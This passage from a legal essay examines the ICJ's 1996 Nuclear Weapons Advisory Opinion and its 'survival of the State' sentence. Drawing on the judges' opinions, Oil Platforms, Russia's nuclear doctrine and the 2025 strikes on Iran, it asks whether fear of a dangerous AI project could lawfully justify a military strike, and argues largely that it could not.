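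An advocate could try to widen self-defence itself by arguing that a sufficiently dangerous AI project amounts to an imminent attack. Some States and lawyers hold that a State may act against such an attack before it begins. The argument concerns the meaning of Article 51, and the Court did not address it in paragraphs 38 to 48. If it succeeded, a strike that respected humanitarian law would be ordinary self-defence, and the survival sentence would play no part in justifying it.

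Higgins dissented, and she hedged her interpretation ("presumably", "it seems") because she found the text obscure. The majority never endorsed it. Still, her reading makes parts 2C and 2E consistent with each other, which a reading that suspends Article 51 cannot do.

### Whether self-defence can excuse a breach of humanitarian law

Higgins meant her reading as a criticism. If the Court left open whether a use "contrary to humanitarian law might nonetheless be lawful", a State with a good enough reason to fight might be free to ignore the rules on how to fight. She objected that this went beyond anything the nuclear-weapon States had claimed.

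Paragraph 86 of the opinion supports her reading. The Court recorded that nobody had argued for freedom to use nuclear weapons without regard to humanitarian constraints. Russia's counsel had told the judges that the restrictions on methods of warfare "definitely also extend to nuclear weapons", and the United States had said that the law of armed conflict governs nuclear weapons just as it governs conventional ones. The United Kingdom had proposed asking first whether the use meets the requirements of self-defence, and then whether it conforms to the law of armed conflict. None of the three had suggested that passing the first test could make up for failing the second.

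Guillaume noticed the same thing but drew a different lesson from it. He remarked that the States had all argued as if the law on the use of force and humanitarian law were unrelated, and that none had asked how they relate. Škiljan (2026), in *30 Years of the Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion*, paired his remark with a passage from Weeramantry's dissent. Weeramantry wrote that the law on the use of force only opens a door, and that "whoever enters that door must function subject to the jus in bello", the Latin name for humanitarian law. He called the idea that a lawful war justifies a breach of humanitarian law "a total non-sequitur".

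Keeping the two bodies of law apart matters because nearly every government at war says it is defending itself, and many believe their survival depends on winning. If that belief could excuse breaches, humanitarian law would be weakest in the wars where civilians most need it. *The Nuclear Weapons Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2004), an article on this distinction, argues that the Court misunderstood how the two bodies of law relate and may thereby have weakened humanitarian law's restraining influence.

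The best case on the other side comes from *Separate Opinion of Judge Fleischhauer* (1996). Fleischhauer accepted that nuclear weapons offend against humanitarian law. He called the nuclear weapon in many ways "the negation of the humanitarian considerations" behind that law, because it strikes civilians and soldiers without distinction and its radiation does not stop at a neutral State's border. But he thought it would be wrong to end the inquiry there.

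A State under an all-out attack, perhaps with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, might exhaust every other option and have to either use a nuclear weapon or surrender. A total ban on nuclear weapons would then deny it self-defence altogether, just when it needs it most. Under the Charter, the State must report to the Security Council, but Fleischhauer pointed out that this does not guarantee quick or effective help. An absolute ban would thus give humanitarian law precedence over the right of self-defence, and he could find no rule of international law that ranks one above the other.

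He concluded that, because humanitarian law and self-defence are of equal rank, a lawyer must look for their "smallest common denominator". He seems to have meant the solution that gives up as little as possible of either. Under that solution, humanitarian law excludes nuclear weapons in almost all cases, and self-defence keeps them available as a last resort when an attack threatens the victim's existence.

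Fleischhauer also reached the same result in a second way. The Court may apply general principles that all legal systems recognise, and he thought one of them is that no legal system may demand the suicide of one of its subjects. He found confirmation in the policy of deterrence. What States do only out of courtesy or habit is not evidence of law, but the nuclear powers had based deterrence specifically on the right of self-defence, other States had tolerated it, and the Security Council had known this when it took note of the nuclear powers' assurances in 1995.

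Weeramantry's image of the door does not quite answer this serious argument. Fleischhauer described a conflict between two rules in which obeying one means losing all benefit of the other. He did not claim that a just cause excuses whatever is done in its name. It is fair to ask why humanitarian law should always prevail in such a conflict, and Shahabuddeen supplied one reason. He asked whether a State's need to defend itself could be reconciled with the equally imperative need not to imperil the human species in doing so, and which should give way if it could not. When the means of defence might also destroy third States, the victim is deciding about their survival as well as its own.

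The claim of equal rank has also become harder to defend. The Court called the fundamental rules of humanitarian law "intransgressible" in paragraph 79, but declined in paragraph 83 to say whether they are peremptory norms. As Škiljan recounted, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, wrote in 2001 that the Court's description seemed to justify treating the basic rules as peremptory, and in 2022 it put them on a list of such norms. Self-defence is not on the list. Fleischhauer's defenders could reply that the list is expressly incomplete and that not every rule about weapons is a basic one. The list also includes the ban on aggression, so an argument that survival excuses a state from complying with the Charter might conflict with a peremptory norm as well.

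Even if Fleischhauer was right, his exception would not permit a strike on an AI project before an armed attack, and he went furthest towards recognising an exception of the judges who voted for paragraph 105(2)E. His argument begins with a "victimized State", and in paragraph 6 he insisted that the ordinary conditions of self-defence "would also always have to be met". He described the remaining margin for lawful use as extremely narrow.

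Fleischhauer's principle about suicide is the only part of his reasoning that might extend further. If the law cannot require a State to let itself perish, it may not matter whether the cause is an army or a computer program. Fleischhauer did not address this, because he used the principle only to support a conclusion about self-defence. Defences for those who break a rule to save themselves, such as the plea of necessity, are separate and have their own conditions.

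### A narrower reading

One can also read the survival sentence so that neither body of law overrides the other. In *The Advisory Opinion on nuclear weapons*, Greenwood stressed how abstract the General Assembly's question was. He called the view that nuclear use is always lawful "obvious nonsense", noted that no State had treated such use as wholly outside the law, and thought the majority quite right to reject the view that it is always unlawful. Whether a use is lawful must then depend on its circumstances, and the Court could not examine every combination of circumstances in advance.

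From this starting point, the survival sentence may mean only that the judges could not tell, without a concrete case, whether a given use of nuclear weapons in extreme self-defence would comply with humanitarian law, not that self-defence might override that law. The requirement in part 2D would then apply without exception.

Greenwood's account of how the two bodies of law relate, in *The Law of Weaponry at the Start of the New Millennium*, fits this reading. He wrote that humanitarian law limits what a State may do in self-defence, but "it is not intended to prevent the effective exercise of the right". That sounds close to Fleischhauer, but Greenwood was explaining how the rules are built. They are written on the assumption that armies will kill and destroy, and they forbid harm that has no military use or that outweighs the military benefit. A State can usually defend itself within such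 rules, so it has less need for permission to break them.

If the only question is whether a use complies with humanitarian law, it should not matter how desperate the State is, and it is hard to explain why the Court mentioned survival at all. Higgins's account of humanitarian law suggests that survival can count as part of the military advantage weighed against harm to civilians. Even a legitimate target may not be attacked if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to that advantage. For a nuclear weapon, she wrote in paragraph 21, the advantage would have to relate to the very survival of a State, or to sparing its population vast and severe suffering, and no other method of eliminating the target could be available.

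However, a State's survival can count only where the law calls for balancing. The bans on attacking civilians and on using weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets involve no balancing, whatever is at stake. There is also some doubt about how much weight survival can carry. The 1998 Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct overall military advantage anticipated". A State's survival is the aim of a whole war, so a commander may struggle to present it as the direct advantage of destroying one target.

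Burroughs (2026), an analyst at the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, gave a less doctrinal explanation for the Court's silence. In *Remarks of John Burroughs*, delivered at an anniversary conference in The Hague, he said that the questions of reprisal, deterrence and extreme self-defence are linked, and that the seven judges in the majority were not ready to declare it illegal to rely on nuclear arms to deter a nuclear attack. If he is right, the sentence on state survival avoids condemning an existing defence policy, and the judges may never have agreed on how the two bodies of law relate.

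The nuclear powers have used the sentence without claiming that it frees them from humanitarian law. The Simons Foundation's *Humanitarian Law, Human Security* quotes the British government's response that the opinion required no change of policy, because Britain would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies. The US Defense Department's law of war manual, in a 2016 edition quoted in Highsmith's *On the Legality of Nuclear Deterrence* (2019), requires that nuclear weapons be directed at military objectives and that the expected harm to civilians not be excessive. The United States had described its duties to the Court in much the same way two decades earlier.

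### What has changed since 1996

Most of the newer law concerns whether nuclear weapons can ever comply with humanitarian law or human rights. In its General Comment No. 36 (2018), the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, said that the threat or use of nuclear weapons is incompatible with respect for the right to life and may be a crime under international law. The passage Škiljan quoted makes no exception for a State's survival.

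The comment is an expert body's interpretation and does not bind States, but it conflicts with the Court's approach in 1996. The Court held then that the right to life continues to apply in war, but that only the law of armed conflict can determine whether a particular killing is arbitrary. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg (2021), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion*, doubt that the Court would rely on the law of armed conflict alone today. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the occupied Palestinian territory, the Court recognised that some situations fall under both human rights law and the law of armed conflict. They expect the judges to consider both if the nuclear question returned to the Court, and they do not rule out a finding that a nuclear explosion is difficult to reconcile with the right to life.

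In General Comment No. 36, the Committee calls on States to take all necessary measures to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but those measures must be "in accordance with their international obligations", which include Article 2(4). If a similar duty to stop a lethal AI project could be inferred, it would be subject to the same limit.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons challenges the survival sentence more directly, because its parties promise never to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. According to Škiljan, it had 75 parties in July 2026. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg, who counted 52 early in 2021, do not consider the treaty customary law and suspect that it will have little influence on the Court until nuclear-armed States begin to join.

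Highsmith, who spent thirty years as a lawyer at the US State Department, raised the kind of objections that keep those States away. He thought that the treaty paid too little attention to the technical and political difficulty of eliminating nuclear weapons. He argued that only a verifiable treaty could eliminate them and that the nuclear powers would not consider one until the world was much safer. Until then, he regarded deterrence as legal, partly because a policy of deterrence is too general and conditional for a court to assess as it would a particular threat. He was less sure that using the weapons would be legal, and conceded that if the United States carried out its nuclear plans, many people might judge that it had harmed civilians excessively or failed to distinguish them from soldiers.

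Whether the Court would now answer differently is disputed. Nagan's *Simulated ICJ Judgment* is the ruling he thought it should give. His imagined Court declares in 2012 that the law is no longer uncertain and perhaps never was. It cites the spread of nuclear weapons to more States, the danger nuclear war poses to the climate, and a concept of sovereignty that has come to include obligations to humanity. It also asks whether one party's self-defence can be justified if it endangers the security of the whole. The exercise is a limited guide to what real judges would do, because Nagan was arguing for a result and misreports the *Lotus* case as a victory for France.

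Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg are more cautious. They note that critics have attacked the *non liquet* from several sides, and that judges "would be less than human" if they took no notice. They think it likely that the Court would find even low-yield nuclear use unlawful in most if not all circumstances, because of the risk of escalation. But they are not certain that the overall result would change, because they expect the practice of the most powerful States, which still keep nuclear weapons and plan around them, to be decisive. Their forecast seems the better one, since the Court gave weight to deterrence in 1996 and States still practise it.

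On 8 July 2026, the opinion's thirtieth anniversary, Peace and Health Blog's *The ICJ Advisory Opinion* (2026) reported that views were divided on whether the disarmament movement, whose campaign led to the case, had got the result it wanted.

The outcome of this debate has limited bearing on the argument about AI, because neither a stricter nor a more permissive Court would change the first row of the table. A stricter Court would shrink or abolish the undecided case in the last row, while a more permissive one might adopt Fleischhauer's view and allow some nuclear use there. Boothby and Heintschel von Heinegg call it uncontroversial that Article 2(4) applies to nuclear weapons, and they expect any new opinion to give the ban on force suitable prominence.

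Burroughs reports that the Court's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change cited the 1996 opinion in support of a duty to prevent significant environmental harm, which extends to global concerns. The Court also found a duty to cooperate in protecting the environment. Burroughs sees the same idea of prevention, on a larger scale, in the 1996 finding that States must negotiate nuclear disarmament. An opponent of superintelligence could build on these duties to argue that governments must restrain dangerous AI projects at home and negotiate about those abroad, without claiming a right to bomb them.

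## What counts as a threat to a State's survival, and who decides

The case that the International Court of Justice left undecided covers a State defending itself against an armed attack only if the State's survival is at stake. The Court used the word "survival" in paragraphs 96, 97 and 105 without defining it, and did not explain who decides whether the danger is grave enough. Both omissions matter to the argument about AI. Its advocates have to extend the idea of survival from a State under attack to a world threatened by a technology, and the lack of a fixed meaning makes that suspiciously easy.

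### Four things a State might lose

The usual definition of a State is in the Montevideo Convention, a 1933 treaty among American States. It requires a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other States. A State can lose some of these and keep the others, so the scope of the exception depends on which loss counts as the end of the State.

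A State's survival could mean its continued legal existence. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, drove out its government and declared the country annexed. The Security Council held that the annexation had no legal validity, and other governments went on treating Kuwait as a State. On that reading, even Kuwait's survival was arguably never in danger, because modern law does not recognise conquest, and the exception would cover almost nothing.

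Survival could instead mean independence. Germany occupied Denmark within a day in April 1940. The king kept his throne, a Danish government stayed in office until 1943, and most Danes lived through the war, but Denmark had still lost control of its own affairs. This is probably the most natural meaning of survival, and under it any attempt at conquest threatens a State's survival, even if the occupation that follows is mild.

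A meaning that includes the government is harder to defend. The United States and its allies overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, but Iraq kept its borders and its seat at the United Nations. If the fall of a government counted, a dictator could treat the end of his own rule as the extreme case the Court had in mind. Many wars with limited aims would also qualify, since losing a war often brings down the government that fought it.

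Finally, a State's survival could mean the survival of its population. In Rwanda in 1994, the organisers of the genocide and their followers murdered at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. Rwanda remained a State throughout and even held a seat on the Security Council. This meaning would best support the argument about AI, because people who fear superintelligence are most afraid that it would kill everyone. But it would also cover pandemics and famines unless some other condition excluded them.

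Higgins gives the last meaning some support. In paragraph 18 of her dissent, she wrote that military necessity could justify the suffering that nuclear weapons inflict on soldiers only in the most extreme circumstances, such as defence against "untold suffering or the obliteration of a State or peoples". She evidently thought that the loss of a people might count as well as the loss of a State. However, she was applying humanitarian law to a war that had already begun, and was not listing reasons to start one.

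The political scientist Dill gives the most exact definition in *Threats to State Survival as Emergencies in International Law*. To threaten a political community's survival, a threat must be armed, and it must endanger both the lives of many members and the community's cultural, political and legal character. Her examples include Ukraine under Russian attack, France and Britain in 1940, and Israel between 1948 and 1973. The attacker need not be a State. She thinks the armed group ISIL could have posed such a threat in the Middle East.

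A superintelligence that killed or subjugated a whole population would meet Dill's second and third conditions. A project to build one seems unlikely to meet the first, an armed threat, unless its owners meant to use it as a weapon. Dill notes that the International Law Association defined a public emergency more loosely in 1985, as a threat to the organised life of the community, without requiring an armed threat. She added that requirement because armed threats are the focus of her paper, so her definition does not show that unarmed dangers cannot threaten a State's survival. But a definition of a public emergency determines when a government may suspend ordinary law at home, and gives it no authority over another State's territory.

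The nuclear powers did not always use the word "survival" in 1996. Shahabuddeen mentioned their "flexible references to 'vital security interests'", although he thought the survival of the State was the general theme behind them. Vital interests are considerably broader than survival, because a State can have a vital interest in a shipping lane or an oil supply and survive the loss of either.

### The older right of self-preservation

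States invoked their survival long before 1996, under the name of self-preservation. Green's *Self-Preservation* describes this as an umbrella term for several justifications that lawyers now distinguish, including self-defence, reprisals and necessity. Before the United Nations, most scholars regarded self-preservation as a right of States, and many as a duty. It could justify force even against a State that had done nothing wrong.

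The right of self-preservation also covered much more than a State's existence. Green quotes US Navy regulations of 1948 that define self-preservation as protecting the State, "its honour, and its possessions", along with the lives and property of its citizens. Because this definition includes honour, a government could use it to justify fighting almost anyone.

The Charter broke up this general right and left self-defence as the only ground on which a State may use force on its own authority. Green therefore treats self-preservation as a historical idea that explains why some modern rules exist but has no legal force of its own. The British jurist Ian Brownlie had already called it "vague and obsolete". Even in its heyday, the right to self-preservation was limited on paper, since the Montevideo Convention recognised a State's right to provide for its "conservation and prosperity" but made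 it subject to the rights of other States under international law.

Green writes that even a State facing absolute destruction must keep any forcible response within the requirements of self-defence. Dean Acheson, a former US Secretary of State who advised President Kennedy during the Cuban Missile Crisis, declared that "the survival of States is not a matter of law", but Green says this is no longer correct. He acknowledges that a notable minority of scholars revived the idea of self-preservation in the early 2000s, mainly to deal with terrorism, but considers this dangerous because the idea has no clear limits.

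Green suggests that the 1996 opinion may be read as implicitly accepting self-defence against a threat of force, before anyone has used force, which would help the advocate. This reading is generous, because it relies on a sentence in which the Court declined to decide anything, and Green adds that the lawfulness of such action remains controversial. It also would not extend to AI without further argument, because a threat of force comes from someone who may carry it out.

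In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma*, Koroma (1996) accused the Court of creating a "new category called the 'survival of the State'" that people would see as an exception to the ban on force, to Article 51 and to humanitarian law. In his view, this revived the idea of self-preservation, which States had used before the Charter as a pretext for violating the sovereignty of others. He wrote that self-defence exists "within and not outside or above the law". *The notion of state survival in international law* (Kohen, 1999) is a chapter on the Court's phrase in a volume of essays on the opinion.

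Koroma probably overstated what the Court had done, since part 2C of the reply, which he supported, leaves Article 51 intact. His objection works better as a warning about how others might read the opinion. Anyone who treats survival as a reason for force separate from self-defence is reviving the doctrine Koroma described, as people do when they argue that a danger from AI, rather than an armed attack, justifies force.

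### Who judges the danger

A government that believes its country is about to perish will not wait for a court. Dill quotes the political scientist John Mearsheimer, who said that a State in trouble "can't dial 911" because nobody will come to its rescue. But the government's judgment is not necessarily final. A person who shoots an intruder also decides alone and in haste, and a jury may later find the shooting unnecessary.

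Lawyers settled on much the same answer between the wars. States renounced war in the Briand-Kellogg Pact of 1928, but several governments declared that each State alone could decide whether it needed to fight in self-defence. As Koroma recounts, Hersch Lauterpacht found this claim self-contradictory, because a State making it relies on a legal right while refusing legal assessment. Lauterpacht called the right of self-defence "absolute" in the sense that no law could disregard it, but "relative" because courts may determine whether, how far and for how long a State needed to use it.

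The Nuremberg Tribunal applied this idea in 1946. The defence argued that Germany had invaded Norway to forestall an Allied landing, and that Germany alone could judge whether the invasion was necessary. The judges replied that whether action was "in fact aggressive or defensive" must ultimately be open to investigation or adjudication "if international law is ever to be enforced".

The International Court of Justice has since ruled on how strict that review should be. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the US flag, and injured six of its crew. The United States blamed Iran and, three days later, destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf. After a mine damaged a US warship and injured ten sailors in April 1988, American forces attacked two more platform complexes as part of a larger operation against Iran's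 navy. Iran sued under a 1955 treaty between the two countries, which allowed measures "necessary to protect" a party's "essential security interests".

The United States argued that it had considered the attacks necessary in good faith, and that a State acting in good faith deserved "a measure of discretion". The Court rejected this argument in paragraph 73 of the judgment, reproduced in the case-law database WorldCourts. It held that measures taken in self-defence must have been necessary for that purpose, and that this requirement is "strict and objective, leaving no room for any 'measure of discretion'".

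The judges then applied the requirement in detail. In the International Court of Justice's *Plates-formes pétrolières* (2003), known in English as *Oil Platforms*, the United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it, and it failed. The satellite pictures were not clear enough, and the many press and shipping reports that blamed Iran might all have come from a single source. Mines with Iranian serial numbers had turned up near the damaged warship, which the Court called "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". It also found that the attacks on the platforms had not been necessary, partly because the United States had complained to Iran about mines but never about military activity on the platforms. (Iran still lost its claim, on the separate ground that the attacks had not interfered with the commerce the treaty protected.)

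Nobody in *Oil Platforms* claimed that the survival of the United States was at stake, so an advocate can say that the Court has never applied this standard to a State in mortal danger. But the Court stated the standard for self-defence in general, and it would be strange if a State could escape review by claiming a greater threat. The evidence in an AI case would also be much weaker. In *Oil Platforms*, mines with serial numbers did not satisfy the judges, whereas a State that had bombed a data centre would have to rely on disputed expert forecasts about a system that did not yet exist.

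Dill describes the law as less strict in practice. She compares two kinds of domestic emergency. When someone attacks an individual, domestic law allows self-defence within fixed limits that a court can enforce, and nobody may kill fifty bystanders to save themselves. When an enemy threatens the whole community, domestic law tends to let the government do whatever is necessary, because the legal system cannot outlive the community.

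Dill finds that international law treats a State only partly like the individual, even though the law would outlast the death of any one State. It lets the victim State decide the aims of its defence, how much force is proportionate to them, and when to stop. She can justify letting the State decide the aims and when to stop, because this helps the warring States return to the law afterwards. But she does not think States should judge proportionality for themselves, because that could let a war escalate until it endangers everyone.

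This seems to clash with *Oil Platforms*, where the Court found the 1988 operation a disproportionate response to damage to one warship. But the Court ruled fifteen years later, and only because the 1955 treaty gave it jurisdiction. In most wars no court hears the case, so Dill's account is closer to how States experience the law. Still, the discretion she describes begins only after an armed attack, a requirement she counts among the limits that are absolute and open to judicial review.

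### Russia's changing threshold

Russia's published nuclear doctrine shows how easily a government can change its own threshold for using nuclear weapons. The version President Putin approved in June 2020 allowed a nuclear response to an attack with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. It allowed a nuclear response to a conventional attack only when the very existence of the State was in jeopardy, which is close to the Court's wording.

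In November 2024, during the war in Ukraine, Putin approved a new version that replaced this condition. Russia may now consider using nuclear weapons if conventional aggression critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. This threshold is lower, because a State can lose a province without ceasing to exist. Russia also claims several Ukrainian regions as its own, so by its own account a threat to its "territorial integrity" could include Ukraine retaking land that most States regard as Ukrainian.

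A nuclear doctrine is partly meant to frighten opponents, and is not a considered statement of what the law allows. Still, Russia's looser meaning of survival matters for anyone who cites paragraph 105(2)E, because the 2024 doctrine goes beyond the one case the Court left open. Both versions of the doctrine still require aggression against Russia or an ally.

### Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025

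Israel claimed that its survival was at stake before any nuclear attack had occurred. On 13 June 2025 it began Operation Rising Lion, striking Iran's nuclear facilities, missile programme and key personnel. In its letter to the Security Council, Israel said it aimed to neutralise "the existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear weapon and missile programmes. According to L'Orient Today, Foreign Minister Gideon Saar presented the strikes as the last chance to act.

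Israel's strike on Iran is the closest recent parallel to an attack on an AI project. Israel feared a technology that Iran had not finished building, and thought waiting would make the danger impossible to remove. In *THE ISRAELI STRIKE ON IRAN*, Karnavas asked whether the law can require a State to wait until a nuclear bomb has gone off.

Many international lawyers answered that the strikes were unlawful. Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) calls them manifest violations of the Charter, because no armed attack on Israel by Iran or its allied armed groups was under way or imminent. A contributor to Just Security agreed that the strikes were clearly illegal, and noted that Israel's letter of 17 June referred to defending "its security and very existence" but did not expressly invoke self-defence or mention Article 51.

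Another essay on Just Security accepts Israel's factual claim that there was growing evidence of Iran violating its obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that Iran posed a long-term existential threat to Israel. It still finds good reason to regard force against a threat that is not imminent as unlawful, even if the threat is to a State's existence. The essay points out that the Security Council took the same approach in 1981, when it strongly condemned Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor in Iraq as a clear violation of the Charter.

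The essay then raises the question of whether anticipatory self-defence was the right framework, a point Israel's defenders pressed. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, argues that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict, so the strikes were a further stage of it. Alternatively, it argues that the Iranian nuclear programme posed an "imminent and existential threat" and that Israel met the conditions of necessity and proportionality. It expressly denies that the operation was preventive self-defence.

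The argument that Iran and Israel were already at war has some substance, because they had exchanged direct strikes in 2024 and Iran had long armed groups that attacked Israel. Critics dispute whether that conflict was still going on in June 2025 and whether it could justify a campaign of this size. A State could not make a similar argument for attacking an AI laboratory in a country with which it was at peace.

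The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, invoking collective self-defence under Article 51. Iran, in a letter published by the United Nations (2025), called this claim "legally unfounded" and the bombing an act of aggression. Danny Danon, Israel's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that the United States had removed "the greatest existential threat", according to the International Bar Association's *Airstrikes on Iran*. In the same article, Federica D'Alessandra, who co-chairs the association's Rule of Law Forum, noted that the State using force bears the burden of showing that the threat is imminent.

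Other governments were divided. Russia and China condemned Israel's strikes, while the G7 leaders affirmed that Israel had a right to defend itself. The G7 statement shows that powerful States may tolerate an early strike against a country they distrust. But the G7 leaders appealed to self-defence, and they did not claim that a State whose existence is threatened may use force without first suffering an armed attack.

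### How far the idea of survival stretches

The war of June 1967 is a better precedent for Israel's supporters. Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground before Egypt had attacked. Neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly condemned Israel for striking first, and many lawyers still cite the strike as lawful anticipatory self-defence. Egypt had massed troops near the border, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed a strait to Israeli ships, so Israel could argue that an attack was close, though historians and lawyers dispute whether it was.

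Even this precedent rests on an expected attack by an identifiable enemy. So do the arguments for the 2025 strikes, whose defenders used "imminent" alongside "existential". In none of these cases did States or a court accept that a threat to survival justified force when no armed attack had happened or was about to happen. A threat to survival seems to have made some States more willing to believe that an attack was imminent. That helps a government in Israel's position, but not one facing an AI developer who only wants to sell a product and is not preparing an attack on anyone.

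An advocate could respond by widening the meaning of survival to cover any danger to a population, whatever its source. Other governments could then use the wider meaning too. A government racing to build superintelligence could claim that falling behind a rival would end its independence, and that its survival therefore required it to continue. If a foreign air force bombed its data centres, that government would have suffered an armed attack, and its claim to self-defence would be much easier to prove than the attacker's.

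## Whether humanity's survival can take the place of a State's

The second premise of the argument for force is that humanity's survival matters at least as much as one State's. Hardly anyone would dispute this as a claim about value. But the argument also requires a legal claim, that if the law gives latitude to a State whose survival is at stake, it must give at least as much to a government that acts to protect everyone.

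### The argument from the greater peril

A State needs a population, so if every human being dies, every State ends too. Whoever endangers humanity therefore endangers all of the roughly two hundred States, including the one that wants to act. On this reasoning, human extinction includes the danger the Court mentioned, the end of a State, and adds the loss of everyone who would have lived later.

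The best legal support for substituting humanity's survival for a State's comes from Shahabuddeen, who wrote that "a world without people is a world without States". He cited the fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun, who reported the jurists' view that laws exist to preserve civilisation. From this he concluded that the ultimate purpose of any legal system, including international law, is to preserve the human species. He conceded that the UN Charter does not stipulate that mankind will continue, but he thought it rests on that assumption, which is no less fundamental for being implicit. The preamble's stated aim of saving "succeeding generations" from war presupposes that there will be later generations.

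In the same passage Shahabuddeen wrote that a civilised society is not one that "knowingly destroys itself, or knowingly allows itself to be destroyed". The first half condemns nuclear war, and the second seems to imply that restraint is not enough, since a society that sees a danger coming and does nothing has allowed itself to be destroyed. An advocate of force could therefore cite the sentence as strong support from a judge of the Court.

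All this shows that humanity's survival matters to the law, perhaps more than anything else, but not that the law permits force to protect it. Legal permissions have conditions, and even a graver danger may not meet them. A householder may fight off a burglar who attacks him, but he may not claim self-defence if he burns down a factory because he believes its fumes will one day poison the whole town. The danger he fears would threaten far more people, but the factory's owner is not attacking anyone. Any legal excuse for the arson would have to come from another rule.

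The survival sentence in paragraph 105(2)E has a similar condition. It covers extreme self-defence, which requires an armed attack, and a danger does not become an armed attack because many lives are at stake. The law's purpose also does not determine which means a State may use. The Charter is also meant to protect future generations, and one way it does so is by forbidding States to attack each other.

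### How the judges used human survival

Bedjaoui compared the two kinds of survival directly in paragraph 22 of his declaration. He called a State's right to survival fundamental and similar in many respects to a "natural" law. But a State that uses nuclear weapons to save itself may endanger all mankind, because such use tends to escalate. He therefore thought it "quite foolhardy" to put a State's survival unhesitatingly above every other consideration, in particular the survival of mankind. This warning against ranking the State first falls a little short of ranking mankind first in every case, though an advocate could fairly say that it leans that way. On either reading, it gives a State in danger a reason for restraint.

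Koroma thought the Court's finding implied that a State, to ensure its own survival, "can wipe out the rest of humanity". He regretted that the Court had not served as "a shield of humanity" by strengthening the existing system of war prevention, which, as he described it, includes the ban on force, the Security Council's powers and the duty to settle disputes peacefully. In his view, the ban on force helps protect humanity, so an advocate who sets it aside for humanity's sake is removing some of that protection.

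*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* argues that using nuclear weapons is illegal "in any circumstances whatsoever", partly because it threatens all life on the planet. Weeramantry objected even to the word "generally" in the Court's finding, because he feared that a nation might use the smallest loophole to make itself "the sole judge in its own cause". His objection applies fairly well to a government that decides alone that a foreign AI project will kill everyone.

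Shahabuddeen argued that the idea of sovereignty itself limits a State's rights. Sovereign States exist side by side, so the rights of each must fit within the framework that contains them all, and no State can have a right to destroy that framework by annihilating mankind. In his view, States never had such a right, so no prohibition was needed to take it away.

All four opinions treat human survival as a reason against using force, while the argument about AI treats it as a reason for using force. The majority's opinion is also a problem for that argument. Bedjaoui reported that the Court always kept in mind that nuclear weapons could destroy all mankind, but that it "could not say what the law does not say". Since humanity's survival was not enough to produce a complete ban on nuclear weapons, it is hard to see how it could be enough, by itself, to lift the Charter's existing ban on force.

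The advocate can reply that concern for humanity favoured restraint in 1996 because the danger came from the weapons, and that the same concern favours stopping an AI project when the project is the danger. This reply is partly right, because nobody had asked the judges about a danger that force might remove, and their opinions do not show that they would have ignored one. Shahabuddeen's limit on sovereignty might also apply to a government that builds superintelligence, if the technology is as dangerous as its critics fear.

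Even then, one State's breach would not entitle another to bomb it. Koroma cited an estimate of more than 40,000 nuclear warheads worldwide, whose massive use could annihilate the human race. If a danger to human survival were enough to permit force, any State could lawfully have bombed the missile silos of all five declared nuclear powers, and those powers could have bombed each other's. Bedjaoui, who thought that humanity was living under "a kind of suspended sentence", argued instead that States owe the whole international community a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament and to achieve it.

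An attack on missile silos could start the war it was meant to prevent, and an attack on a data centre can carry a similar risk. An advocate might object that a data centre cannot fire back, but the country it is in may be able to. Many of the leading AI developers are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons, so an attack there would put human survival at risk in order to protect it. Human survival then counts both for and against the attack, and whether the attack is justified depends on how likely each catastrophe is.

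Shahabuddeen thought a risk of annihilation was enough to condemn nuclear weapons, even if most uses would not lead to it. But he also wanted evidence that the international community, and not just a single State, regarded the weapon as capable of destroying mankind. He had no such evidence for chemical and biological weapons, so he did not extend his conclusion to them. For nuclear weapons he could cite, among other texts, a document that the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 1978, which referred to a "threat to the very survival of mankind".

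The comparable record on AI is thinner. At a summit in Britain in 2023, twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed that the most advanced AI models could cause catastrophic harm. Their statement does not mention extinction, and they are a small minority of States.

### Who may act for humanity

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs against a Member of the United Nations", and humanity is not a member. One State may defend another under the same article, but in its 1986 Nicaragua judgment the Court required the victim to declare that it had been attacked and to ask for help, neither of which humanity can do.

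The law sometimes treats humanity as having rights of its own. Bedjaoui mentioned the "common heritage of mankind" and the partial success of efforts to make the international community a legal subject. The clearest example is the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which vests the rights to deep-seabed minerals in "mankind as a whole". The same article has the International Seabed Authority exercise those rights on mankind's behalf. A government cannot mine the seabed just by declaring that it acts for mankind. So even if humanity has a right to survive, someone still needs the authority to enforce it.

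The Security Council comes closest to having that authority for armed force. Under Article 24 of the Charter, UN members agree that the Council acts on their behalf in keeping the peace. It may respond to a "threat to the peace" before any armed attack, so it could in principle authorise force against a superintelligence project. But the United States and China each hold a veto and would presumably use it to protect their own projects.

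An advocate will see the veto as a failure of the system, and may well be right. States have faced the same failure over mass atrocities. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, during the Kosovo conflict, without the Council's authorisation, and lawyers have argued ever since about whether a State may use force to save foreign civilians. At a 2005 UN summit, world leaders accepted a responsibility to protect populations from genocide and similar crimes, but the collective military action they agreed on was to go through the Council.

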